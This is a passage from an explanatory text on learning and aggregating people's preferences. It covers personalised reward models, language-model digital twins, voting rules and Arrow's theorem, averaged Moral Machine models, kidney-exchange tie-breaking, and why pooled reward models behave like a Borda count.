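Developers of language models face the same problem with far more features. Their standard reward models are Bradley–Terry models fitted to the pooled choices of many users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. The pooled model scores the two answers about equally, which satisfies neither user.

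*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests several ways to personalise a model. Some give the model a user's past choices, or a written summary of them, along with each new question. Others compress those choices into a list of numbers, or start from shared settings and adjust some of them for each user. All of these methods need to be compared with an unpersonalised model, because a model can still predict a person's choices well without having learned anything particular about that person.

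*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison unusually direct. It uses an existing reward model to turn each answer into 4,096 numbers, which replace hand-picked features such as minutes and poverty. Each user's weights are the sum of a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation, with a penalty on large deviations. Setting all the deviations to zero shows what they contribute.

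Personal deviations from the shared weights did not measurably improve predictions. The test covered 200 users of Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between answers, with a median of 225 judgements each. The existing reward model predicted 64% of held-out judgements and the new one 67%, but removing every personal deviation changed the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Restricting the test to people with at least 250 judgements made no difference. For 60 new users, learning a deviation from five judgements lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and learning one from 50 judgements was still no better than using the shared weights. A second dataset, PRISM, also showed no reliable benefit, though it has far less data per person.

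The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with sharply conflicting tastes, and predicted 91% of their held-out choices from individual weights, against 52% from shared ones. When they planted two opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The result for real users shows that a few hundred choices per person do not guarantee a useful individual model. Those users may still have wanted different things, since their differences may be weaker than the artificial ones or may not show up in the 4,096 numbers.

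A smaller study found a similarly slight benefit from dividing people into groups. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) reports 52.1% accuracy for a model trained on pooled data from 21 workers, and 53.2% and 52.7% for separate models of two groups, all barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

High accuracy can also be misleading. Eldagla and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, Low-Rank Reward Modeling (2025), and found an error in its published code. The code stored the preferred answer as plain text but the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. The model could therefore identify the rejected answer by its punctuation in both the training and held-out data. Correcting the error cut accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the existing reward model.

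### Language models as digital twins

A digital twin replaces the fitted weights with a language model. The designer gives the model a record of one person, such as survey answers or an interview, and prompts it to answer new questions as that person would. This could suit virtual democracy well, since a twin can respond to proposals described in ordinary words and doesn't need a fixed list of features.

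Early results for digital twins looked strong. In an experiment by Park and colleagues, summarised in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins built from interviews scored 0.83 on a general social survey, against 0.74 for twins given only demographic facts. Each score is the twin's accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports 0.88 on the same kind of scale for the twins of Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans.

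In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on the Twin-2K-500 participants and their twins. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 questions. The table compares these full twins with twins given less information, using two measures. Closeness is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. Correlation measures how well the twins distinguish people who give higher answers from those who give lower ones.

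| Information about the person | Closeness | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins given hundreds of a person's answers matched that person no more closely than twins given 14 demographic facts, although the correlation was somewhat higher. Twins were less accurate for people with less education or income. Their answers also varied less than people's answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer on average to those of a twin with no personal information than to those of the actual person. A hierarchical model also pulls estimates towards an average, but here the average comes from the language model's training and the designer cannot choose how strong the pull is. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion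 about personality questionnaires, where many models had low average errors simply because they stayed close to typical scores.

Interviews may have produced better results because two hours of conversation reveal more than a questionnaire, or because the test questions overlapped with what people had already said. Peng and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the interview data are not public.

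Neither measure in the table is quite what a voting system needs. If a twin rated every organisation one point too high, its closeness score would be worse but its ranking would be perfect. Pairwise choices provide more relevant evidence. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), volunteers in Brazil chose between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main presidential candidates in 2022. Language models trained on some of the choices predicted the rest more accurately than a rule which assumed that people always favour the candidate who matches their declared political orientation. So the models had learned something beyond party loyalty. It is less clear whether they had learned about individuals, because a pooled model that captured which policies were popular might also beat that rule.

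### What is lost without readable weights

A linear model is easy to check. A contributor who sees a weight of −0.4 per minute can object that it is too high, and a designer can change it and work out the new ranking by hand. If the contributor thinks an organisation's size should not count, the designer can remove that feature. An extra minute always changes the score by the same amount, so people can predict how the model will treat unusual cases. The weights may still misdescribe the person's reasoning, especially when features overlap, but the error is visible in the weights.

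None of this is possible directly with 4,096 numbers produced by a neural network. Removing a feature is also difficult, because information about it may be spread over many of the numbers. Eldagla and colleagues tried to interpret their shared weights by comparing them with concepts such as confidence and repetition, which they defined through example texts written by a language model. The result depended on which language model wrote the examples. For repetition, two language models given identical instructions produced examples whose directions were largely unrelated and slightly opposed, so the same reward model could seem to favour repetition or penalise it.

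A digital twin can explain its votes fluently, but an explanation that a language model writes afterwards may not describe how it reached its answer. A contributor who disagrees with a twin's vote cannot correct a weight and can only supply more information, which may not have the intended effect.

Giving up readable weights does not always improve accuracy. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, used machine learning to improve a model of Moral Machine choices step by step while keeping it simple enough to explain. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) makes a digital twin more readable by replacing the person's full survey transcript with an explicit account of which earlier answers bear on a new question, and in which direction. The share of answers that the language model predicted exactly rose from 57%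 to 62% when checked against one survey wave, and from 56% to 63% against another. A contributor could read such an account and point out a mistake in it, but nobody can inspect in the same way how the language model turns it into an answer.

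## Combining many rankings into one

Once every contributor has a preference function, a computer can rank any list of organisations on each person's behalf. The designers then have to choose an aggregation rule to combine these rankings, and well-known rules can produce different results even for a very small set of rankings. Suppose the functions of five contributors rank three organisations, *a*, *b* and *c*, like this.

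| Contributors | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| 2 | *b* | *c* | *a* |

Under the Borda count, a first place earns two points and a second place one. Organisation *b* gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points, *a* gets 3 × 2 = 6 and *c* gets 2, so *b* comes first. Yet three of the five contributors prefer *a* to both *b* and *c*, which makes *a* the majority winner. If *c* is closed that day, *a* also wins under Borda, by 3 points to 2, even though no contributor has changed their preference between *a* and *b*.

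### The case for each winner

Three of the five contributors rank *a* first, so it would win a vote against any other destination for the food. The charity would also find *b* awkward to defend to those three people. *b* finishes ahead of *a* only because *c* is on the list, and all five contributors think *c* is worse than *b*. Felsenthal (2010) compared 17 voting procedures and judged Copeland's and Kemeny's the most desirable for electing one of several candidates. Both always choose the majority winner when there is one.

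The argument for *b* is that a group's opinion includes more than its first choices. Nobody ranks *b* last, while two people rank *a* last. The average position of *b* is 1.6, against 1.8 for *a*. Across all head-to-head contests, *b* gets seven votes (two against *a* and five against *c*) and *a* gets six. These totals are the Borda scores. The Borda count therefore measures how much support an alternative gets in its contests, while the majority criterion depends only on whether it wins them. Borda and Condorcet disagreed about this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes the debate as still unsettled.

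The winner depends on how many points a second place is worth. If a first place is worth 1 point, a second place *s* and a last place 0, then organisation *a* scores 3 and organisation *b* scores 2 + 3*s*, so *b* wins whenever *s* is more than a third. The Borda count sets *s* at a half, so *b* wins, but we can't tell from the rankings whether a half is the right value.

### Four rules compared

Plurality counts only first places, so *a* gets 3, *b* gets 2 and *c* gets none. It can choose an alternative that most people rank last. In an example from *Voting Methods*, eight of 21 voters rank one candidate first and the other 13 rank it last. That candidate wins under plurality because the 13 split their first places between two rivals, although either rival would beat it 13 to 8 head to head. Plurality also works poorly for long lists. With 23 contributors, at most 23 of 380 organisations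 can receive a first place, and the rest tie on zero.

Copeland's rule compares every pair of alternatives by majority vote and scores each alternative by its wins minus its losses. Here *a* scores 2, *b* scores 0 and *c* scores −2. The margin of victory doesn't matter, so *b*'s 5–0 win over *c* counts the same as *a*'s 3–2 win over *b*.

Kemeny's rule selects the collective ranking that conflicts least with the contributors' own. For each possible ranking, it counts the pairs that each contributor would put in the opposite order and adds up the counts. The ranking *a*, *b*, *c* matches three contributors' rankings and conflicts with each of the other two on two pairs, a total of four conflicts. Borda's ranking, *b*, *a*, *c*, has five. The ranking *b*, *c*, *a* has six, and the remaining three have at least nine each.

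| Rule | Information used | Collective ranking | Difficulty with 380 organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Each contributor's first choice | *a*, *b*, *c* | Trivial |
| Borda | Every position in every ranking | *b*, *a*, *c* | Easy |
| Copeland | The winner of each head-to-head vote | *a*, *b*, *c* | Easy, with 72,010 votes to count |
| Kemeny | The votes on each side of every head-to-head vote | *a*, *b*, *c* | Possibly infeasible |

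Kemeny's rule chooses among all possible rankings of the alternatives. Three alternatives have six rankings, twelve have 479,001,600, and the number for 380 has 817 digits. A good algorithm does not have to check them all, and it may finish quickly when contributors largely agree. However, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every profile. This difficulty is a reason to avoid Kemeny's rule on long lists, but not a reason to prefer Borda to Copeland.

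In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) prove that many well-known rules for combining rankings select the same winner when the model that generates the rankings meets certain conditions. Rankings from a few separate people need not fit such a model, and those of the five contributors do not.

### Majority cycles

The smallest profile without a majority winner has three contributors. The first ranks the organisations *a*, *b*, *c*; the second ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*; and the third ranks them *c*, *a*, *b*. Two of the three prefer *a* to *b*, two prefer *b* to *c*, and two prefer *c* to *a*. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each contributor's ranking is consistent.

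If the charity chose by knockout, the winner would depend on the order of the votes. If *a* faces *b* first, *a* wins that vote and then loses to *c*. If *b* faces *c* first, *a* wins overall, and if *a* faces *c* first, *b* does. Plurality, Borda and Copeland leave all three organisations tied, and Kemeny's rule leaves a tie between the contributors' own three rankings.

Majority voting cannot produce cycles if an odd number of contributors all judge by the same single scale. Suppose only an organisation's size mattered, and each contributor had an ideal size and liked organisations less the further they were from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then always produces a ranking, with the median contributor's favourite at the top. Food donations involve several considerations at once, so designers cannot assume that cycles won't arise.

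The mathematician Donald Saari used cycles to argue for the Borda count. In his view, the opinions of the three contributors in the cycle cancel out because together they treat the organisations symmetrically, so adding such a trio to a larger group should not affect the result. Adding two of these trios to the original five contributors gives every organisation six more Borda points, so *b* still leads *a* by one. In the head-to-head votes, *a* beats *b* by 7 to 4 and *b* beats *c* by 9 to 2, but *c* now beats *a* by 6 to 5, so there is no longer a majority winner. A supporter of *a* can reply that the trios are not neutral between *a* and *b*, since four of the six extra people prefer *a*. The two sides disagree about whether a preference for *a* over *b* counts by itself or only as part of a whole ranking.

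Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more alternatives, any rule that always chooses the majority winner will sometimes give a contributor a better result if they stay away. The Borda count never does this, because a contributor always gives the current winner more points than any alternative they like less.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid all such trouble. He began with conditions that a good rule might have to meet and looked for rules that met them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states the result, if there are more than two alternatives, no aggregation rule satisfies all five of these conditions for a fixed, finite group of people:

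- Unrestricted domain requires the rule to work for every possible profile, including profiles with ties in people's rankings.
- Social ordering requires the result to be a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto requires the collective ranking to put *x* above *y* whenever every contributor strictly prefers *x* to *y*.
- Non-dictatorship means that there is no contributor whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else prefers.
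- Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the collective order of *x* and *y* to depend only on how each contributor orders *x* and *y*. If those individual orders are the same in two profiles, the collective order must be the same too, however people rank everything else.

For any four of the conditions, some rule satisfies all four. Deciding each pair by majority vote satisfies every condition except social ordering, because majority preferences can form cycles. Always copying the same contributor's ranking violates only non-dictatorship.

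The Borda count violates independence. Suppose the two contributors who ranked the organisations *b*, *c*, *a* change their order to *b*, *a*, *c*. They still prefer *b* to *a*, and the other three still prefer *a* to *b*. But *a* now has 8 points and *b* has 7, so a change of opinion about *c* has reversed the order of *a* and *b*. Copeland's rule meets the other four conditions, as does Kemeny's rule once it has a way of breaking ties, so the theorem implies that both violate independence too.

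How much this matters depends on how reasonable independence is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Arrow says surprisingly little has been said to justify it. Arrow argued that society can ideally observe preferences among available options, but not among unavailable ones. That is a weak objection to the Borda count in virtual democracy, because a preference function can score an unavailable organisation as easily as an available one. If *c* could take the food, it also isn't irrelevant in the ordinary sense, and Gerry Mackie has objected that the condition excludes information about such real options. By placing *c* between *b* and *a*, the two contributors may be showing that they see a wide gap between *b* and *a*, but they could give the same ranking if they saw almost no difference between *c* and *a*.

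### When the list of alternatives changes

Arrow's condition concerns changes in people's rankings of a fixed list of alternatives. For a food charity, the list itself can also change, because an organisation may be closed or unable to take a particular donation. Under Borda, the two problems have the same cause, because the difference in points between two organisations depends on how many others people rank between them. Fioravanti and colleagues give a smaller example, in which one person ranks *a*, *b*, *c* and another ranks *b*, *c*, *a*. Borda puts *b* first with three points to two for *a*, but without *c* they tie.

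Longer lists can magnify the effect. Suppose the list in the five-contributor profile gains more organisations like *c*, which all five contributors rank below *b* and two rank above *a*. Each one adds five points to *b* and only three to *a*. With ten such organisations, *b* leads by 52 points to 33, although the vote between *a* and *b* is still 3–2 for *a*. Anyone who controls the list could therefore influence the result by adding near-duplicates.

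Before counting points, a designer should at least remove organisations that cannot take the food. If the computer ranks all three and then strikes out *c*, the food goes to *b*, but if it strikes out *c* first, the food goes to *a*. Eligible organisations with no realistic chance of coming first still affect the order of the others.

One remedy would be to score every organisation against a fixed reference list. The list could include imaginary organisations, because the preference functions can rank those too. An organisation would earn a point each time a contributor preferred it to one on the list. The order of *a* and *b* would then stay the same whichever other organisations were available that day. But it would depend on the designer's choice of list, so contributors would have good reason to ask how the designer chose it.

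### What rankings leave out

Plurality, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny are ordinal rules, which use the order in which each person ranks the alternatives and ignore the fitted scores. Arrow thought that adding different people's utilities made no sense, because there is no way to say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh another person's opposite one. Fitted scores have the same problem, since their size partly reflects how consistently a person answered.

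Ordinal rules ignore strength of feeling, so they treat very different situations alike. Suppose we could measure how good each contributor thinks each result is, on one scale for everybody. Both cases below produce the rankings in the five-contributor profile.

| | Each of the three gives *a*, *b*, *c* | Each of the two gives *a*, *b*, *c* | Total for *a* | Total for *b* | Lowest score for *a* | Lowest score for *b* |
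|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 5 | 30 | 47 | 0 | 9 |
| Case 2 | 10, 4, 0 | 1, 6, 3 | 32 | 24 | 1 | 4 |

A utilitarian rule chooses the alternative with the highest total, which is *b* in the first case and *a* in the second. An ordinal rule has to give the same answer in both, so it must miss the highest total in at least one. A rule that protects the worst-off contributor chooses the alternative whose lowest score is highest, which is *b* both times. In the second case, choosing *b* reduces total utility by eight points but raises the lowest score from 1 to 4. This rule resembles John Rawls's difference principle, which favours the arrangement best for the worst-off. In a food charity, though, the worst-off contributor may be a donor whose opinion is repeatedly overruled, and the people with the least to eat may not be contributors.

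Cardinal rules such as these need comparisons between people, which pairwise choices cannot provide. Adding scores requires a common unit, and protecting the worst-off requires comparing how satisfied different people are. For example, subtracting 1,000 from all of one contributor's scores changes neither that person's choices nor the order of the totals, but the contributor now always looks worst-off and alone decides every result under a rule that protects the worst-off. Amartya Sen proved that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not avoid an impossibility like Arrow's unless the measurements are comparable between people.

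A common response is to rescale everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, learn a separate reward function for each stakeholder, assume this scale for all of them "without loss of generality", and then combine the rewards in several ways. Rescaling does not affect predictions of one person's choices, but it can change the result when scores are added together. In the second case above, *b* now scores 0.4 from each of the three contributors and 1 from each of the two, so it wins with a total of 3.2 against 3 for *a*. Rescaling treats the gap between best and worst as equally important to everyone, which may be defensible as a way to give people equal influence but does not measure how much each person cares.

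Contributors could instead grade the alternatives, for example as excellent, acceptable or poor. Ranking by the median grade meets versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades, so the order of two organisations depends only on their own grades. But people have to mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If their standards may differ widely, grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a close variant of Arrow's theorem applies.

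### How well rankings can stand in for utilities

Someone who accepts the utilitarian goal can still use rankings and ask how much total utility the choice is likely to lose. Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023), in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, study the ratio between the total utility of the chosen alternative and that of the best one. In the worst case, rules that use only rankings and no chance give no useful guarantee on this ratio, even if each person's utilities add up to one. The paper therefore looks at averages, assuming that each person's utilities are independent random draws from the same distribution.

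With two alternatives, majority rule gives the highest expected total utility whatever the distribution of utilities. With more, the best rule awards points for each position equal to the average utility of an alternative in that position. If utilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of three alternatives averages 0.75, the middle one 0.5 and the worst 0.25. These steps are equal, as in the Borda count, so *b* would be the better guess for the five contributors. If each person typically had one strong favourite and saw little difference between the others, a second place would be worth much less and *a* could be the better guess.

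Designers rarely know the distribution, so Gonczarowski and colleagues propose binomial voting, which does not depend on it. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and their median is *m*, the rule's expected total utility is at least *m*/2 times the best possible. With three alternatives it awards 7, 4 and 1 points, which again puts *b* first. With 380, however, a contributor's 170th choice would get about 98% as many points as the first, which would do little to help a dispatcher who wants the best dozen. The assumption of independent draws also fits food rescue poorly, since contributors who agree that need matters will tend to favour the same organisations.

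### Estimating a Borda ranking without models

An organiser can estimate a Borda ranking directly from pairwise judgements, without modelling each person's preferences. An alternative's Borda score is the number of choices it would win if every person judged every pair. In the example, five people judging three pairs make 15 choices, of which *b* wins seven, *a* six and *c* two.

The method in *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* picks a participant and a pair of alternatives at random, asks the participant to choose, and adds one to the winner's tally. After many repetitions, it ranks the alternatives by their tallies. Each answer has a 7 in 15 chance of adding to *b*'s tally and a 6 in 15 chance of adding to *a*'s, so with enough answers *b* will almost certainly lead.

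The paper also proves how many answers are enough. With *m* alternatives, the organiser needs at most

(2*m*/ε²) × ln(2*m*/δ)

answers to bring every alternative's share of the wins within 2ε/*m* of its true share, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of participants does not appear in the formula, so each person has fewer questions to answer as more people join.

In practice, far fewer answers may be enough. The paper's test of the method used the judgements of 308 people about proposals for Finland's off-road traffic law. On one topic, everyone ranked all five proposals, which amounts to 3,080 comparisons. In a simulated run, the method found the correct order after 281 comparisons, about one per person.

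A small charity with a long list is in a much worse position. For 380 organisations, with ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the formula gives about 730,000 answers. Extrapolating the trend in the Finnish data gives about 32,000, although that trend comes from topics with no more than 15 proposals. Even the lower figure would require nearly 1,400 answers from each of 23 contributors, and each new donation would need a new set of answers.

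The method also relies on the organiser to choose people and pairs at random. If *b* were compared mostly with *c*, it would win nearly every comparison, and the tallies would not show why.

Individual preference functions can rank organisations and distances that nobody has judged, and they give each person a separate vote, though only a predicted one. A few random answers from each participant can be enough to estimate the group's Borda ranking, but not any one person's ranking. With only those answers, the organiser cannot show contributors how they voted, identify who is worst off under a decision, or apply a proportional rule that gives minorities a share of the decisions over time.

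## Replacing many individual models with one

A charity with 23 contributors can run all their preference functions on each donation and count the rankings. With a million contributors this may take too long, and with only a few answers from each person the functions may be poor. Designers can instead fit a preference function to each person and average the weights, which gives an averaged model, or skip the individual functions and fit a pooled model to everybody's judgements.

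Both shortcuts change how much each person counts. In a Borda count over individual rankings, everyone has the same number of points to give. In an averaged model, someone whose model has large weights moves the mean further than someone whose model has small ones. In a pooled model, every judgement adds one term to the log-likelihood, so a person who answers 100 questions counts as much as ten people together who answer ten each.

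### Averaging the Moral Machine models

Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model to each Moral Machine visitor, then took the plain mean of the 1.3 million sets of weights. The 23 features were the counts of characters, whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. In an emergency, a car would only have to multiply each possible outcome's features by the mean weights, add up the results and choose the outcome with the highest total.

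Ideally, the single model would generate the same mix of rankings as the individual models combined. The researchers saw no straightforward way to find the weights that come closest to this mix, so they matched scores instead. They proved that averaging the individual models' weights brings the single model's score for every alternative as close as possible to the average of the individual scores.

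To test the shortcut, they compared its choices with those of a Borda count over the individual models. A full count would have taken extremely long, so they approximated it by repeatedly picking a visitor at random and drawing one ranking, noise included, from that visitor's model. Across 3,000 test cases, the two methods chose the same winner 98.2% of the time with two alternatives and 95.1% with ten. In simulations with five alternatives, agreement rose to 93.9% as the number of voters grew.

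These figures do not show whether the individual models were correct. Both methods used the same fitted models, so a mistake about a visitor's preferences affected both. The two methods could agree just as closely even if 14 answers per visitor were too few and most of the models misrepresented their visitors' preferences.

### Why the voting rule stops mattering

Borda and Copeland choose different winners in the profile of five contributors, but they always choose the same one once a single Thurstone–Mosteller model has replaced the individuals. This is because of a property called swap dominance. Alternative A swap-dominates alternative B if every ranking that places A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. A single model generates many rankings because it is noisy, and Noothigattu and colleagues treat this mix as a profile. If the model gives the shelter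 a higher value than the pantry, then "shelter, programme, pantry" is at least as probable as "pantry, programme, shelter", and the same holds for every other such pair of rankings.

Suppose a voting rule treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike, and never harms an alternative for rising in someone's ranking. By the theorem, such a rule must choose the alternative with the highest value, perhaps in a tie. Suppose instead that the rule picked the pantry and rejected the shelter, although the shelter had the higher value. If we swap the two organisations in each of the surplus rankings that favour the shelter, the pantry only rises and the shelter only falls, so the pantry must still win and the shelter must still lose. But the new profile is the old one with the two names swapped, so a rule that treats alternatives alike must now pick the shelter, which is a contradiction.

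Plurality, Borda and Copeland all meet these conditions, so the car can choose the outcome with the highest value without counting any votes.

The same reasoning explains why the averaged model stays consistent when alternatives are removed. With a Borda count over the five contributors' rankings, closing *c* changes the winner from *b* to *a*. In the averaged model, each alternative's value depends only on its own features, so the best one remains the best when others drop out. Noothigattu and colleagues prove this for Borda and Copeland applied to such a model, and consider it especially desirable for a system that faces a different set of options each time.

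Fioravanti and colleagues extend the approach to weaker forms of dominance. They argue that, because so many rules agree, a designer can justify a decision by citing the good properties of all of them. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the properties apply to the rankings that the single model generates, in which people differ only by chance. Among the five contributors, neither *a* nor *b* swap-dominates the other. Three rank *a*, *b*, *c* and nobody ranks *b*, *a*, *c*, which favours *a*, but two rank *b*, *c*, *a* and nobody ranks *a*, *c*, *b*, which favours *b*. The rules agree about an averaged model because averaging has removed the lasting disagreements between people that make the rules give different results.

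### How an average can overrule a majority

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Three contributors judge organisations by size, in hundreds of clients, and by the local poverty rate, in tens of percentage points. Two contributors each give size a weight of 1 and poverty a weight of 2, while the third gives size a weight of 5 and poverty a weight of 1. Organisation *x* has 100 more clients than *y*, but its local poverty rate is ten percentage points lower, so *x* differs from *y* by (1, −1).

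For each of the first two people, *x* scores 1 − 2 = −1 relative to *y*, so they prefer *y*. For the third, *x* scores 5 − 1 = 4. In a vote, *y* wins the food by two to one, but the average score favours *x* by two-thirds of a point.

A designer could scale each person's weights to length one so that large weights don't dominate the average. Length here is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The first two people's weights each have length 2.24, and the third person's have length 5.10. After scaling, the average narrowly favours *y*.

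| | Score of *x* minus *y*, raw weights | Scaled to length one | Scaled, with size in units of 50 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two people | −1 | −0.45 | −0.49 |
| Third person | 4 | 0.78 | 1.49 |
| Average of all three | 0.67 | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Choice | *x* | *y* | *x* |

The last column measures size in units of 50 clients instead of 100. This halves every weight on size and doubles the gap in size, so nobody's preferences change. But the lengths change, and *x* wins again. A designer could avoid this by dividing each person's weights by the spread of their scores over a fixed list of organisations, but then the result would depend on the list.

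Normalisation therefore changes how much influence each person has. Without it, people with larger weights have more influence, which is reasonable if the weights show how strongly they feel. But large weights can also come from answering consistently or from giving too few answers. Scaling each person's weight vector to the same length limits these effects but does not give each person one vote, because someone who strongly prefers *x* can still outweigh two people who slightly prefer *y*.

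The Moral Machine test did not show much of this problem, perhaps partly because of how it sampled votes. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a person with a gap of −1 has a 16% chance of choosing *x*, and a person with a gap of 4 has a chance of almost 100%. On average, *x* gets 44% of the sampled votes and loses. If everyone's weights were a tenth as large, the chances would be 46%, 46% and 66%, and *x* would win with 53%, as it does in the averaged model. Sampling lets mild preferences count for less, much as averaging does. If each person's most likely ranking were counted instead, *y* would win in both cases, so agreement with such a count could be lower than 98.2%.

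### Pooled judgements in kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them trade donors. An algorithm looks for the set of trades that gives the most transplants, but several sets often tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used a pooled model to break the ties.

The researchers first asked 100 online workers which attributes of patients ought to matter. The three most popular categories were age, health-related behaviour and general health. They gave each category two values, making eight types of patient. Another 289 workers then each judged all 28 pairs of types, for a total of 8,092 judgements. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all of these judgements to give each type a score.

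| Patient | Pooled score | Evenly spaced weight |
|---|---|---|
| Age 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Age 30, rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| Age 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| Age 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| Age 30, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| Age 70, rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.995 |
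| Age 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| Age 70, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.993 |

Among the solutions with the most transplants, the algorithm picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. In five-year simulations, it matched about 62% of patients, the same as an algorithm without priorities, but it matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. The priorities mainly affected patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type.

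Noothigattu and colleagues had these scores in mind when they warned against treating choice probabilities as measures of worth. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks scores nearly ten times as high as one who drinks heavily because, according to the model, about 91% of people would choose the first patient. Those people might prefer that patient only slightly.

Freedman and colleagues raise the same doubt, and tested whether it matters by replacing the scores with the evenly spaced weights in the table. These weights keep the order of the types but make the gaps between them tiny, and the simulated matches hardly changed. The sizes of the gaps can still decide a particular tie. Suppose one solution saves the top and bottom types and another saves the second and third. The first solution wins by 1.003 to 0.339 under the pooled scores, but the second wins by 1.997 to 1.993 under the evenly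 spaced weights. Such cases evidently had little effect on the overall proportions.

This answer to the objection works only for breaking ties. If the algorithm could give up transplants to raise the total score, one patient of the top type would outweigh one patient from each of the other seven types combined, since those seven scores add up to 0.483. Freedman and colleagues considered the scores inappropriate for such decisions because survey respondents never compared different numbers of patients. They present the study as a proof of concept and do not recommend using these weights in a real exchange.

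### What a pooled model computes

When people's preferences differ, no single preference function can match all their answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled answers then ranks alternatives by their Borda scores, even though nobody has chosen a voting rule.

For example, if each of the five contributors judges all three pairs, the Bradley–Terry strengths that best fit the 15 judgements are about 1.36 for *b*, 1 for *a* and 0.29 for *c*.

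| Comparison | Share of contributors | Pooled model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 60% | 42% |
| *a* over *c* | 60% | 78% |
| *b* over *c* | 100% | 82% |

The model is wrong about every pair, and even reverses the majority between *a* and *b*, but its total for each alternative is correct. For *b*, the predictions add up to 58% + 82% = 140%, the same as the actual 40% + 100%. Maximum likelihood guarantees this match, because if an alternative's predicted wins fall short of its actual wins, raising its score improves the fit. The model therefore gives higher scores to alternatives with more wins, and the number of wins is the Borda score.

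The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair is equally likely to appear. If nearly all the questions compared *a* with *b*, the model would have to fit that 60% closely and would put *a* first. The proof also assumes that each alternative can have any score, while real systems calculate scores from features or with a neural network. It does allow a penalty on large scores.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of machine learning and voting, describes this Borda-like aggregation as a feature of widely used methods for training language models. It also relays a warning that chatbot answers differ from candidates on a ballot, because there are a vast number of them and the model producing them changes as data comes in. Sampling many similar weak answers can change the order of the better ones, as with near-duplicates on a charity's list.

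Pooling has a statistical advantage when each person answers only a few questions. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats the data as a random sample of people paired with questions. For yes-or-no questions, Qiu proves that a rule's agreement with the sample will be close to its agreement with the population if the sample is large enough. The more flexible the set of rules being considered, the larger the sample must be. Each person needs to answer only one question, but the result covers only average agreement, so a rule may still go against a particular person's preferences.

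### When the average person loses

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. A single model trained on all users' judgements learns to leave out the grant, even though this helps the majority only slightly and greatly harms the students who need the grant.

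Distortion measures this kind of loss as the average utility of the best available choice divided by the average utility of the choice the system makes, usually in the worst case. Suppose 80% of users are wealthier and value answers at 1 with the grant information and 1.1 without it, while the other 20% value them at 10 and 0. The average utility is 2.8 with the information and 0.88 without it. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, the pooled model leaves the information out, and the ratio is about 3.2. Without limits on people's utilities, the ratio could be arbitrarily large.

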